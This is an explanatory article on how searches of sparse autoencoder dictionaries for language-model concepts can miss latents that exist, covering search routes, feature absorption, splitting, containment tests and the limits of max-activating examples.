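# How feature searches miss concepts that a sparse autoencoder dictionary contains

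## What a dictionary is and how people search it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a language model into a long list of separate units. Researchers call each unit a latent and the full list a dictionary. Many latents match something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, bugs in computer code or flattery. Training leaves the latents unnamed and in no useful order, so anyone who wants the latent for a particular concept has to search for it. The search can fail even when the dictionary contains that latent.

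Finding the right latent has practical uses. In one example from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team's release of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, a model included Chinese in its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the latents by their activity on that answer, found a highly active one for Chinese-language text, and suppressed it. This removed the Chinese while keeping the English answer.

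Some researchers have become less enthusiastic about the method. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-running effort to decompose models fully into components. New dictionaries are still appearing, and Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing them, now lists sets for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

### From activations to latents

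A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called activations. In Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller open models, each list has 4,096 numbers and can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Much of interpretability research rests on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in that space. Under this hypothesis, if the arrow for a token extends far in the "bridge" direction, the model is representing bridges at that token.

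Why not just read the numbers one by one? The usual answer is the superposition hypothesis: a model represents far more concepts than it has numbers, along directions that overlap, and so any single number rises and falls with several unrelated things. How badly this hampers a reader is still in dispute. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that individual neurons, the model's own built-in units, are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. An SAE is an attempt to pull the overlapping directions apart, and it consists of two equations. With small changes of notation, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give them as:

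z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first equation is the encoder. It computes a score for every latent from x, the model's activations at one token. The matrix W_enc has one row per latent, and b_enc shifts each score by a constant. The function σ then sets low scores to zero. Two common designs are JumpReLU, which zeroes any score below that latent's own threshold, and TopK, which keeps only the K highest scores. The result is z, a list of latent activations that is nearly all zeros.

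The second equation, the decoder, uses z to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Each latent corresponds to one column of W_dec, which is a fixed direction in the model's activation space. Suppose that on the word "sorry" only three latents out of 16,384 are active, with strengths 6, 2 and 0.5. Then x̂ is six times the direction of the strongest latent, plus twice the direction of the next, plus half the direction of the last, plus the constant b_dec. Each latent therefore has an activation on each token and a direction that it contributes to the reconstruction whenever it is active.

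Training adjusts both matrices to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z). The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. S(z) is the sparsity penalty, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy training gives up for sparsity. Without the penalty, an SAE could rebuild every activation from thousands of latents, and there would be little reason for any of them to line up with a concept. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of active latents as S(z) in its dictionaries for Qwen3 models. McDougall and colleagues penalise the squared gap between that number and a target, and add a smaller term against latents that are active too often. Other SAEs use the sum of the activations. TopK designs achieve sparsity by fixing the number of active latents, and *Qwen-Scope* allows 50 or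 100 per token.

This training uses no information about concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) prefer to think of an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, where a probe is a simple detector for one property. The labels are added later, usually by another language model that receives passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description. Many papers also call the latents "features", which can be confusing because the same word is used for the concepts that the model itself may use. McDougall and colleagues chose "latent" to distinguish the two.

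The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly. The difference, e = x − x̂, is the reconstruction error, and researchers usually compare its size with the error from always guessing the average activation. The dictionaries that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. The reconstructions therefore missed up to 35 percent of the variance, and the dictionaries may have missed some concepts too. McDougall and colleagues list it as known that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, so a search that finds no latent for a concept can be correct.

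### Why nobody reads a whole dictionary

Templeton and colleagues found that their dictionaries, which had up to 34 million latents, were too large for them to inspect every latent to see whether a concept was there. The dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* range from about 16 thousand latents to about a million. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) typically use one with 2 million in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*.

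The largest dictionaries are too big for one person to read in full. At one minute per latent, a dictionary of 16,384 takes 273 hours, or about seven working weeks, which a determined person could do. A million latents take nearly nine working years. In the 34-million dictionary, about 65 percent of the latents were dead, meaning that they were never active over a sample of ten million tokens, but the remaining 12 million would still take about a hundred working years.

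Each dictionary describes one place in one model. The Qwen Team trained a separate dictionary for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B. Each has about 80 thousand latents, for a total of more than five million at a single sparsity setting. A searcher has to guess which layer to look in before searching.

Automated labelling can cover dictionaries that are too large for people to read through. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimate that labelling a million latents with their open-source pipeline costs 200 dollars. But some latents still can't be labelled. When the team ran a dictionary of 131 thousand latents for Gemma 2 over ten million tokens of web text, cut into short passages, an average of 15 percent of the latents in a layer were never active, so there were no examples to label them from. With longer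 passages, the share fell to 5 percent.

### Four routes to one latent

For example, a researcher might want to find the latent for non-apologies, which are statements that have the form of an apology but admit no fault, such as "We are sorry if anyone felt offended."

The easiest way to search a dictionary is by its labels. A researcher types "insincere apology" and gets back the latents whose labels are closest in wording or meaning. Neuronpedia offers this for more than 50 million latents and other vectors.

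A slower method is to read max-activating examples, the passages in a large text collection on which a latent is most active. The researcher runs the model on one non-apology, notes which latents are most active on "sorry" and "if", and reads the max-activating examples of each. A latent whose examples are all evasive statements by politicians and companies would be a good match. Templeton and colleagues mainly searched with prompts like this, which work well for easy concepts. For example, on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active latent was the one for that bridge.

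For harder concepts, the most active latents often reflect punctuation or particular words in the prompt. A contrast set helps with this. The researcher collects a hundred non-apologies and a hundred sincere apologies, averages each latent's activation over each group, and sorts the latents by the difference. Anything the two groups share, such as the word "sorry", should cancel out.

Attribution starts from a particular output of the model. Suppose the model reads a company's statement and the question "Does the company accept blame?", and answers "No". For each active latent, attribution estimates how much the model's preference for "No" over "Yes" would shrink if that latent were set to zero. The researcher then sorts the latents by this estimate. The estimate is a linear approximation. It takes little compute because one pass through the model covers all latents, whereas actually setting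 latents to zero takes a separate pass for each. In the case studies of Templeton and colleagues, the estimates and the true effects had a correlation of 0.8.

Researchers mix these freely. To find latents behind a model's refusals, He et al. used a single harmful request with a refusal as the answer, and judged latents by how often and how strongly they were active on the refusal. Jørgensen and Hansen took names for latents from the tags on users' posts on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. They matched latents to tags and kept the 50 best pairs that passed their filters.

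### A ranking, a shortlist and an act of recognition

All four routes have the same three steps. A rule ranks the latents, someone decides how far down the ranking to look, and a person or a language model examines the shortlisted latents and judges whether one of them represents the concept. A search can miss the non-apology at any of these steps.

| Route | The ranking fails | The shortlist fails | Recognition fails |
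|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | The label reads "corporate press releases", far from the query | Forty latents with "apology" in their labels come first, and the searcher opens twenty | The label reads "'if' after 'sorry'", and the searcher takes the latent for a point of grammar |
| Max-activating examples | Latents for commas and common words are more active on the test sentence | The latent stands 60th and the searcher reads 30 | The strongest passages are all notices of delayed flights |
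| Contrast set | The non-apologies come from companies and the sincere ones from friends, so business latents lead | A minimum firing rate removes a latent active on few of the texts | The right latent comes top, and the searcher believes its wrong label |
| Attribution | The estimate is near zero although switching the latent off would change the answer | Only the top 100 get a test, and the latent is 140th | Amplifying the latent makes the model sound like a lawyer, and the searcher files it under legal language |

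Real searches show the same faults. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The model had to get from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, to California, to Sacramento. When the team switched off latents one at a time, those for the Lakers, California and Los Angeles were among the five with the largest effect on the answer. By activation, they ranked 70th, 97th and 162nd, so anyone reading only the 50 most active latents would have missed all three. The team calls the example somewhat cherry-picked, so it shows that relevant latents can rank this low but gives little evidence of how often they do.

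Attribution did much better on that sentence. Eight of its top ten latents were among the ten with the largest true effect, compared with three of activation's top ten. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that attribution is a poor approximation on a plateau, where a small change in a latent doesn't affect the output but a large change would affect it greatly.

How far down the list a search goes depends mostly on the resources needed to test each latent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested latents by amplifying or suppressing each one, sampling new answers and having GPT-5 grade them. This was practical for only 100 latents, or one in twenty thousand of a 2-million-latent dictionary. Other searches cut the list with a threshold. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) keeps a latent only if its firing rate differs enough between texts with and without the concept, and only if it fires often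 enough in at least one group. Search tools also have such cuts built in, and a user may not notice them. In *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, Lin (2025) describes a Neuronpedia search that can hide latents that are active too often, since these clutter the results. Lin had to loosen that filter to look for a general "starts with z" latent, expecting it to be active on far more texts than a "zebra" latent. The search then found a candidate that was active on all 427 z-words from a Scrabble list.

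Recognising the right latent is the easiest part of a search to take for granted. In the OpenAI work, one latent pushed a well-behaved model toward harmful answers more strongly than any other on the shortlists. GPT-5 summarised its max-activating examples as long-form political argumentation about policy and governance. A researcher looking for the source of the bad behaviour could have read that summary and moved on. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recognised the latent's role because they also looked at what it made a model write, which was aggressive and incendiary.

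A search can find nothing for three reasons. The model may not represent the concept, the SAE may have failed to capture the model's representation of it, or the dictionary may contain the concept, under some stated definition of "contains", but the search returned no match. The third case is a miss. The results page looks the same in all three cases. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an interactive introduction from Google, shows a map of 16,384 labelled latents and invites readers to search it "to see if a given feature is present". A reader who searches for "non-apology" and gets no result will probably conclude that the feature is absent, but the search examined only the labels.

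## What it means for a dictionary to contain a concept

The three explanations for an empty search require different checks. To find out whether a model represents a concept, researchers usually train a probe on the raw activations. If no probe can tell non-apologies from sincere apologies at a given layer, that layer probably doesn't represent the distinction, and a dictionary has nothing to capture.

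In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this problem with the first letters of words. They studied 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, and for each letter they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70 percent of the tokens starting with that letter. The latent for "b" was inactive on Indonesian verbs that start with "ber-". In the most common type of case, a probe got the first letter right on 97 percent of the tokens that the latent detected but only 36 percent of those it missed, so the model itself encodes the first letter only weakly for many of the missed tokens.

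A concept can also be present in the model and absent from the dictionary. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the squared error used in SAE training doesn't measure whether a particular property can still be read from the reconstructed activations. A concept that shifts the activations only slightly can disappear from the reconstruction while adding little to the squared error, even if a probe reads it easily from the original activations. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the sparsest dictionaries had no latent for a given letter. On many of that letter's tokens, no other latent associated with the letter was active either.

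Whether an empty search is a miss depends on what it means for a dictionary to "contain" a concept. Papers on SAEs use at least four tests for this, and the same dictionary can pass one and fail another.

### Four tests

The single-latent test is the strictest test of whether a dictionary contains a concept. It requires one latent that is active on the concept and on little else. A latent's precision (P) is the share of its activations that fall on real cases of the concept, and its recall (R) is the share of real cases on which it is active. Researchers often combine the two into the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

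Few latents pass a strict version of this test, even for a concept as simple as a first letter. Zhang and colleagues looked at 936 combinations of a dictionary and a letter, and the latent closely matched the letter in only 5 percent of them. More often, the latent covered nearly all of the letter's tokens but was active on 2.7 times as many tokens in total, so its precision was roughly a third. The latent for "b", for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". It seems to represent something like "b near the start", which few people would search for.

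Geometry is part of the reason a single latent can fail to match a concept. In the simplest SAEs, a latent is active wherever a weighted sum of the model's activations exceeds a threshold, so it divides the activation space with one flat boundary. It can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can separate all the concept's cases from all the non-cases. No single latent of this kind can exactly match a concept that is surrounded by other concepts.

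The set test allows a small group of latents to identify the concept together. The searcher can require all of them to be active, which helps when each latent is too broad. In an artificial dataset with a surrounded concept, Zhang and colleagues raised the F1 score from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven in this way. Or the searcher can count the concept as present when any latent in the group is active, which helps when each latent covers only some of the cases. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used this second method for models that process images. Their procedure picks the latent that best matches the labelled images, sets aside the images it covers, and repeats on the rest until the F1 score stops improving. The resulting groups matched human annotations consistently better than single latents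 did.

The classifier test is looser still. A researcher trains a classifier on all the latents and checks whether it can predict the concept. The test is easy to pass because the classifier can add up weak evidence from thousands of latents, none of which is about the concept. Even a few latents can partly detect a concept this way. Zhang and colleagues trained dictionaries on images that excluded tench, a kind of fish, and could still partly detect tench by combining latents learned from other images. It would be odd to call that combination a tench latent, and a searcher would have no single latent to shortlist.

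The intervention test checks whether changing the latents changes the model's behaviour in the way expected from the concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) switched off nine latents at once while a model did a task it had picked up from examples in its prompt. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to 18.4 percent. Switching off nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6 percent on average. The first nine latents matter as a group, although any one of them might be dispensable.

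Testing latents one at a time can mislead when several carry the same concept, because switching off one leaves the others in place and the behaviour may hardly change. *Many Are My Names* (2026) avoids this by steering, which here means amplifying each latent and then pushing it in the opposite direction. But steering is a lenient check. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that steering a few latents can change what a model does even when the concept is spread over many, whereas switching latents off removes a concept completely only if the searcher has found every latent that carries it.

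The intervention test is hard to rank against the others because detecting a concept is different from controlling it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), many latents affected each concept when steered, although the correlational tests had not shown this. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that removing directions that predicted a concept but had little causal effect improved steering by a median of 29 percent, with only a 3 percent drop in detection accuracy. Klotz and colleagues found a related disagreement when they edited a single attribute of an image, such as a bird's belly pattern, and checked whether the matched latents responded. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their latents tended to respond less well to the edits.

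### Splitting

Many concepts fail the single-latent test because the dictionary divides them among several latents. In the simplest case, called splitting, a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary has two or more in a larger one. For example, a "mathematics" latent might be replaced by an "algebra" latent and a "geometry" latent.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a clear case of splitting in Gemma Scope, an earlier set of dictionaries from Google DeepMind for the Gemma 2 models. One dictionary had two latents for words that start with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase. To detect such splits, the team trained a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of a split.

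Splitting is a fairly mild problem for a search. Each of the two L latents has an obvious meaning, and someone who finds one can guess that the other exists. A search that requires 80 percent recall may reject both, but a person reading the shortlist would probably notice the split.

### Absorption, step by step

Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general latent appears to represent a concept but is inactive on some instances of that concept, because more specific latents activate on those instances instead. Chanin and colleagues introduced the idea and showed how it arises in a toy model with four concepts.

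The toy model has four concepts, each a direction in a 50-dimensional space at right angles to the others. Concept 0 is present in 25 percent of the inputs, and each of the other three is present in 5 percent. An input is the sum of the directions of the concepts present in it. The team trained an SAE with four latents on these inputs. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned exactly one latent for each concept.

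Keeping everything else the same, they then made concept 1 occur only when concept 0 did, just as the word "short" always comes with the property "starts with S". After training on these inputs, latent 0 was active only when concept 0 was present without concept 1. Latent 1 was active whenever concept 1 was present, and its direction had become a mixture of both concepts.

The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose an input contains both concepts, so x = a₀ + a₁, where each direction has length 1. The SAE can rebuild x with two latents, each at strength 1, for a total activation of 2. Or it can use one latent that points halfway between the two directions, at strength √2 (about 1.41). Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a smaller penalty. Using the single latent also lowers the average number of active latents for this pair of concepts from 0.30 to 0.25 per input.

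The saving lowers recall. Concept 0 is present in 25 percent of inputs, but latent 0 is now active in only 20 percent, so its recall is 80 percent. Its precision is still perfect, so anyone who checks the inputs on which latent 0 is active will see only correct cases and have no reason to suspect that it misses a fifth of the inputs containing concept 0.

### The latent that misses "short"

The same thing happens in real dictionaries. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16 thousand latents, Chanin and colleagues found that latent 6510 detects words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", where latent 1085 is active instead. Latent 1085 responds to variants of that word, such as "SHORT".

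Latent 1085 carries information about the first letter, although it looks like a latent for one word. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with that of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. However, latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 usually does, so it adds about as much of the S direction.

To check that the model uses the S direction in latent 1085, the team asked it for the first letter of "short" and switched off latents one at a time. Each time, they measured how far the score for S stood above the average score for the other letters. Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the experiment, the effect nearly disappeared.

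Whether this dictionary contains "starts with S" depends on the test. By the single-latent test, it does if the required F1 score is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9. A set of latents can score higher by including latent 1085 and others like it, though each may add only a word or two. A classifier on all the latents can detect "short" by giving some weight to latent 1085. In an intervention on the word "short", latent 6510 fails because its activation is already zero, while latent 1085 passes. A researcher who started from the model's spelling of "short" would therefore find latent 1085, see that it is active on one word, and might well conclude that the dictionary had no latent for the letter.

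### How SAEBench measures absorption

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption by looking for tokens that a probe classified correctly but all the main latents for the letter missed. They counted a token as absorbed if switching off one latent had a much larger effect than switching off any other and that latent's direction was similar enough to the probe's. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

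The team acknowledged two weaknesses in this measure. It misses cases where the main latent is still weakly active or several latents share the absorbed part. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter from the word to the position where it gives its answer.

SAEBench, a set of eight evaluations for SAEs, replaces the intervention with a calculation on the activations. Karvonen and colleagues first train a probe for each letter, which gives a direction p in the activation space. They then choose the main latents for the letter, using the same 0.03 rule for splits. For each token that the probe classifies correctly, they work out how much of the p direction each latent contributes, by multiplying its activation by the overlap between its direction and p. If the main latents contribute less than the model's own activations contain, and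 other latents make up some of the difference, the token gets an absorption score:

score = A / (A + M)

M is the contribution of the main latents and A is the contribution of the absorbing latents. Suppose the model's activations on some word have 10 units of the S direction, of which the main latents supply 4 and the absorbing latents supply 5. The score is then 5/(4 + 5), or 0.56. The score is 1 on a word like "short", where the main latents are inactive. A dictionary's score is the average over all tokens that the probe gets right, counting tokens without absorption as zero.

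The measure now counts partial absorption and works at every layer. But in the published settings, any active latent with a positive overlap, however small, can count as absorbing. Some of the score could therefore come from accidental overlaps between directions, and the score is not direct evidence that the model uses the information the absorbing latents carry.

Karvonen and colleagues applied the measure to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from 4 thousand to 65 thousand latents, except in Matryoshka SAEs, where it rose only slightly. These SAEs learn small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, which helps preserve general latents. A later audit of SAEBench found that only 7 of 34 versions of its metrics separated SAE designs better than chance. But according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the audit didn't test the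 absorption metric, so that metric's reliability is still an open question.

Even Matryoshka SAEs have a milder version of the problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes a "soft" absorption in which the general latent stays active but weakens as the specific one strengthens. A search that ranks latents by activation may then leave the general latent off the shortlist.

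### Absorption without parents and children

Zhang and colleagues found that absorption rarely fits the usual account, in which a specific "child" latent takes over some of the cases of a more general "parent". In one dictionary of about 4 thousand latents, the latent for "s" had a recall of 0.77 and missed 682 tokens. Other latents had absorbed 486 of these, and a single latent accounted for 306. That latent responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56 percent of its tokens started with "s". It overlaps with the "s" latent, but neither is a special case of the other. Across all the dictionaries with absorption, the team examined 7,067 absorbing latents and found none that lay inside its supposed parent.

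They also found that absorption usually involves many latents. In one type of dictionary with 65 thousand latents, a letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. A "small set" that covers everything starting with S may therefore need dozens of latents, most of which look like they represent individual words.

Absorption accounted for only 19 percent of the tokens that latents missed across all 36 dictionaries. Context may matter too. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), adding an adjective to a noun could switch off many of the latents that had been active on the noun alone, although the noun's meaning was still there.

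Finding a latent that is active whenever a more specific one is may not be enough to reassemble a divided concept. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that a parent, the more general latent, must meet this condition, but that latents that are active very often will also look like parents of almost everything. The numbers from Zhang and colleagues support this. When the supposed parent was active on fewer than 1 percent of tokens, 70 percent of the pairs were real cases of a general and a specific concept, such as news media and CNN. When it was active on more than 10 percent of tokens, only 3 percent were.

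### Lost latents can return

The SAEBench results suggest that larger dictionaries are worse for finding general concepts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found that this may be true only up to a point. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. For one of these models, they tracked the latent for the prefix "a" across dictionary sizes. The table gives its recall on four groups of cases.

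| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, the general latent no longer covered most of the cases it had covered before. Separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered between 78 and 89 percent of their own groups, so using these latents as a set would still have found most of those cases. In the largest dictionary, the general latent reappeared alongside the specific ones.

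Peng and colleagues explain this by the limited number of latents in a dictionary. If a dictionary has room for only one latent to represent pets, dogs and cats, it will learn a general pet latent. With room for two, it does better with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no single latent covers all pets. With room for three, it can have a general pet latent as well as one for dogs and one for cats.

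The dictionaries also differed in how many latents could be active per text, with a limit of 32 in the smallest and 128 in the largest. When the team gave the smaller dictionaries the same limit as the largest, the dip disappeared. Too strict a limit therefore seems to be the main cause, which fits the finding in SAEBench that less sparse dictionaries have less absorption. The team hasn't yet tested this on the token-by-token activations inside a language model, where most searches take place. Still, a searcher who can't find a general latent has some reason to try a less sparse dictionary for the same layer.

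*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and Jiao, 2026) uses "absorption" in a second sense, for the case in which one general latent replaces several specific ones, as when "fruit" replaces "apple" and "pear". In the paper's calculation, when k specific concepts are present, sharing one latent lowers the sparsity penalty by λ(k − 1) but adds a total error of kα². The shared latent therefore gives a lower loss when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1). A search for "apple" in such a dictionary could fail even though a search for "fruit" succeeded.

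### Counting one latent or several

The choice of test can determine the result of a search. Suppose a researcher has 100 non-apologies and 100 sincere apologies, and the dictionary has four relevant latents. Suppose also, for simplicity, that no two of these latents are active on the same text.

| Latent | Non-apologies | Sincere apologies |
|---|---|---|
| Main latent for evasive apologies | 60 | 5 |
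| "If anyone was offended" | 15 | 10 |
| "Mistakes were made" | 12 | 4 |
| "Sorry you feel that way" | 8 | 6 |
| Any of the four | 95 | 25 |

Suppose four latents together cover 95 percent of a concept's examples, but the best single latent covers only 60 percent. A search that requires one latent with at least 80 percent recall marks the concept as absent. For the same dictionary, that result is correct if containing a concept requires a single latent that meets the threshold, but it is a miss if a set of latents can meet it together.

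The larger set also produces more false positives. Its precision is 79 percent (95 out of 120), compared with 92 percent (60 out of 65) for the main latent alone. And the researcher first has to find the latents in the set. The latent for "sorry you feel that way" covers only 8 percent of the non-apologies and is nearly as active on sincere apologies, so few people would pick it out on its own.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures recall for sets like this in a small game-playing agent. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent sees a board of nine objects and must put each one into one of four buckets. A hidden rule assigns each shape to a bucket, and the agent learns only whether each move is accepted. There were two possible rules, so a good agent tries one and switches if the game rejects the move.

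The team trained an SAE on the agent's activations at the moments it chose a move. They then looked for eight concepts: the four shapes and the four buckets the agent could choose. For each concept, they selected every latent with at least 80 percent precision and counted how often at least one of them was active when the concept was present.

Across 10,000 held-out samples, these sets had an average recall of 89 percent, with 100 percent for the buckets and 79 percent for the shapes. Their precision was much lower than that of their individual latents, averaging 62 percent and reaching only 51 percent for the buckets. This happens because the latents in a set tend to activate correctly on the same moves but falsely on different ones. If two latents each have 80 correct activations and 20 false ones, and only the correct ones coincide, the pair has 80 correct and 40 false, so precision drops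 from 80 to 67 percent.

Recall may not be this high elsewhere, because the game has only two closely related rules and the team trained the SAE partly to predict the agent's choice of move, which directly favored learning about buckets. Most SAEs for language models have no such training objective. High recall also doesn't mean that a person could find the concept by reading a short list, because the set includes every sufficiently precise latent and has no size limit.

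The more latents a dictionary has, the more likely it is that some will match a concept by chance. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by running the same matching procedure on an untrained SAE with random weights and subtracting its score.

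## What max-activating examples show and hide

Every test of containment requires someone to decide what a latent represents, usually by reading its max-activating examples. If 19 of the top 20 passages are non-apologies, the latent has high precision, at least when strongly active. These passages give no information about recall, because the latent is active on all of them, and very little about what the latent does at lower strengths. Turner, Jermyn and Batson call precision "specificity" and recall "sensitivity" in *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, a 2024 research note from Anthropic.

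### Collecting and reading the examples

The examples come from running the model over a large collection of text. For one latent in a Llama 3.1 8B dictionary, Neuronpedia used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, from the public text collection SlimPajama. Its listed activation density is 0.023 percent, which would mean the latent activates on about 720 tokens in a collection of that size.

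A program picks the passages to display. It can take the k passages with the highest activations, a random sample of the passages that activate the latent, or equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range. It usually trims each passage to a short excerpt around the token with the highest activation and highlights the active tokens.

The searcher looks for something the passages have in common and compares it with the concept. The highlighting helps. If the passages are all non-apologies but the highlighted token is always a comma, the latent may have more to do with punctuation than evasion.

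### Concepts that are missing from the collection

A concept has to occur in the collection to appear among the examples. Suppose non-apologies for data leaks occur once per million tokens. A collection of 3.1 million tokens will have about three of them, so if the latent responds to anything else, most of the top 20 examples will be about that. If they occur once per ten million tokens, the collection has a 73 percent chance of containing none.

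Even much larger collections can be too small. Turner and colleagues searched 160,000 snippets, or about 20 million tokens, for text about the Golden Gate Bridge. They didn't find enough to measure how reliably the bridge latent responds to such text.

A latent that isn't active anywhere in the collection has no examples, so a researcher may assume it is dead. This is often a mistake. Paulo and colleagues found that 15 percent of Gemma 2 latents were inactive on short passages of web text, but only 1 percent were inactive on passages of the same length from the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data. At least 14 of every 15 apparently dead latents were therefore active on other text. Inactivity on one collection is weak evidence that a latent is dead, though some latents are, and SAE designers have ways to revive them during training.

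Latents with few examples are a more common problem. On the web text, 30 percent of latents in the same dictionary were active at most 200 times in ten million tokens. In a smaller dictionary for the same model, with 16 thousand latents, the share was about 10 percent. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary had learned more latents specific to particular kinds of text, and the choice of collection matters most for these latents.

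### A second meaning below the top 20

A concept can be common in the collection but missing from a latent's max-activating examples because the latent responds more strongly to something else. A latent that responds to two or more unrelated things is called polysemantic. For example, *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a dictionary in which one latent was active on both baked cookies and browser cookies.

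Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 of the 100,000 passages in a collection. Of those 1,000 passages, 700 are about delayed flights and mostly contain no apology, and the other 300 are non-apologies.

| Activation | Delayed flights | Non-apologies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 | 150 | 0 |
| 4 to 8 | 350 | 100 |
| Below 4 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 |

Non-apologies make up 30 percent of the passages on which the latent is active, but the top 20 are all about delayed flights. A searcher would have to read more than 150 passages to reach the first non-apology. Someone who reads only the top 20 will reject the latent if they are looking for non-apologies, or accept it if they are looking for delayed flights and think it is much more precise than it is.

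It is hard to say how often this happens in real dictionaries. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested whether latents for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could distinguish different senses of the same word. In each layer, 18 to 32 percent of the active latents could not, and a dictionary four times as large did no better. One latent responded about equally to 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". The paper concludes that this latent represents the form of words rather than a coherent concept, so it isn't a clean case of two meanings. But a searcher who saw only a few of those words could easily mistake it for a latent about one topic.

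In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked at whether the problem is worse for dominant latents, those that account for the largest share of total activation. They gave a language model a description of a latent and three texts with low, medium and high activation, and asked it to rank the texts by activation. Guessing would be right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model ranked the texts correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 percent of the time for the rest.

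The difference is small, and it wasn't significant for two of the seven SAE designs, including JumpReLU. A wrong order can also result from a poor description. However, Zhang and Wang found the same tendency in 210 small artificial dictionaries, where they knew the true concepts and didn't need descriptions. Dominant latents are likely to rank near the top when a searcher sorts latents by activation, so the latents that people inspect most often may be slightly harder to recognise than average.

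### Context outside the window

The searcher usually sees much less of a passage than the model processed. Paulo and colleagues ran the model on 256 tokens at a time but displayed only 32. One of Neuronpedia's labelling methods uses 24 tokens around the strongest activation. An activation can depend on anything earlier in the passage, so its cause may be outside the displayed text.

For example, a company's letter might describe a leak of customer data in its first paragraph and, a hundred words later, add "we regret any confusion this may have caused". A reader of the whole letter can see that this is a non-apology, but in a 24-token excerpt it looks like ordinary politeness, and the searcher might conclude that the latent is about customer service.

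Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found that many latents depend on context that a short excerpt leaves out. They cut each example down to the active token and ten tokens on either side, then reran the model on the shortened text. In Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65 thousand latents, 51 percent of the latents they examined stayed active on fewer than 90 percent of their own examples. In dictionaries with a million latents, the figure was 79 percent.

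Part of this result may be due to position. In a later test, Tian and colleagues noticed that latents were more often inactive when the relevant word came near the start of a text, and shortening a passage moves the word closer to the start. Still, the result suggests that a few words around the peak are often not enough to explain why a latent is active.

### The interpretability illusion

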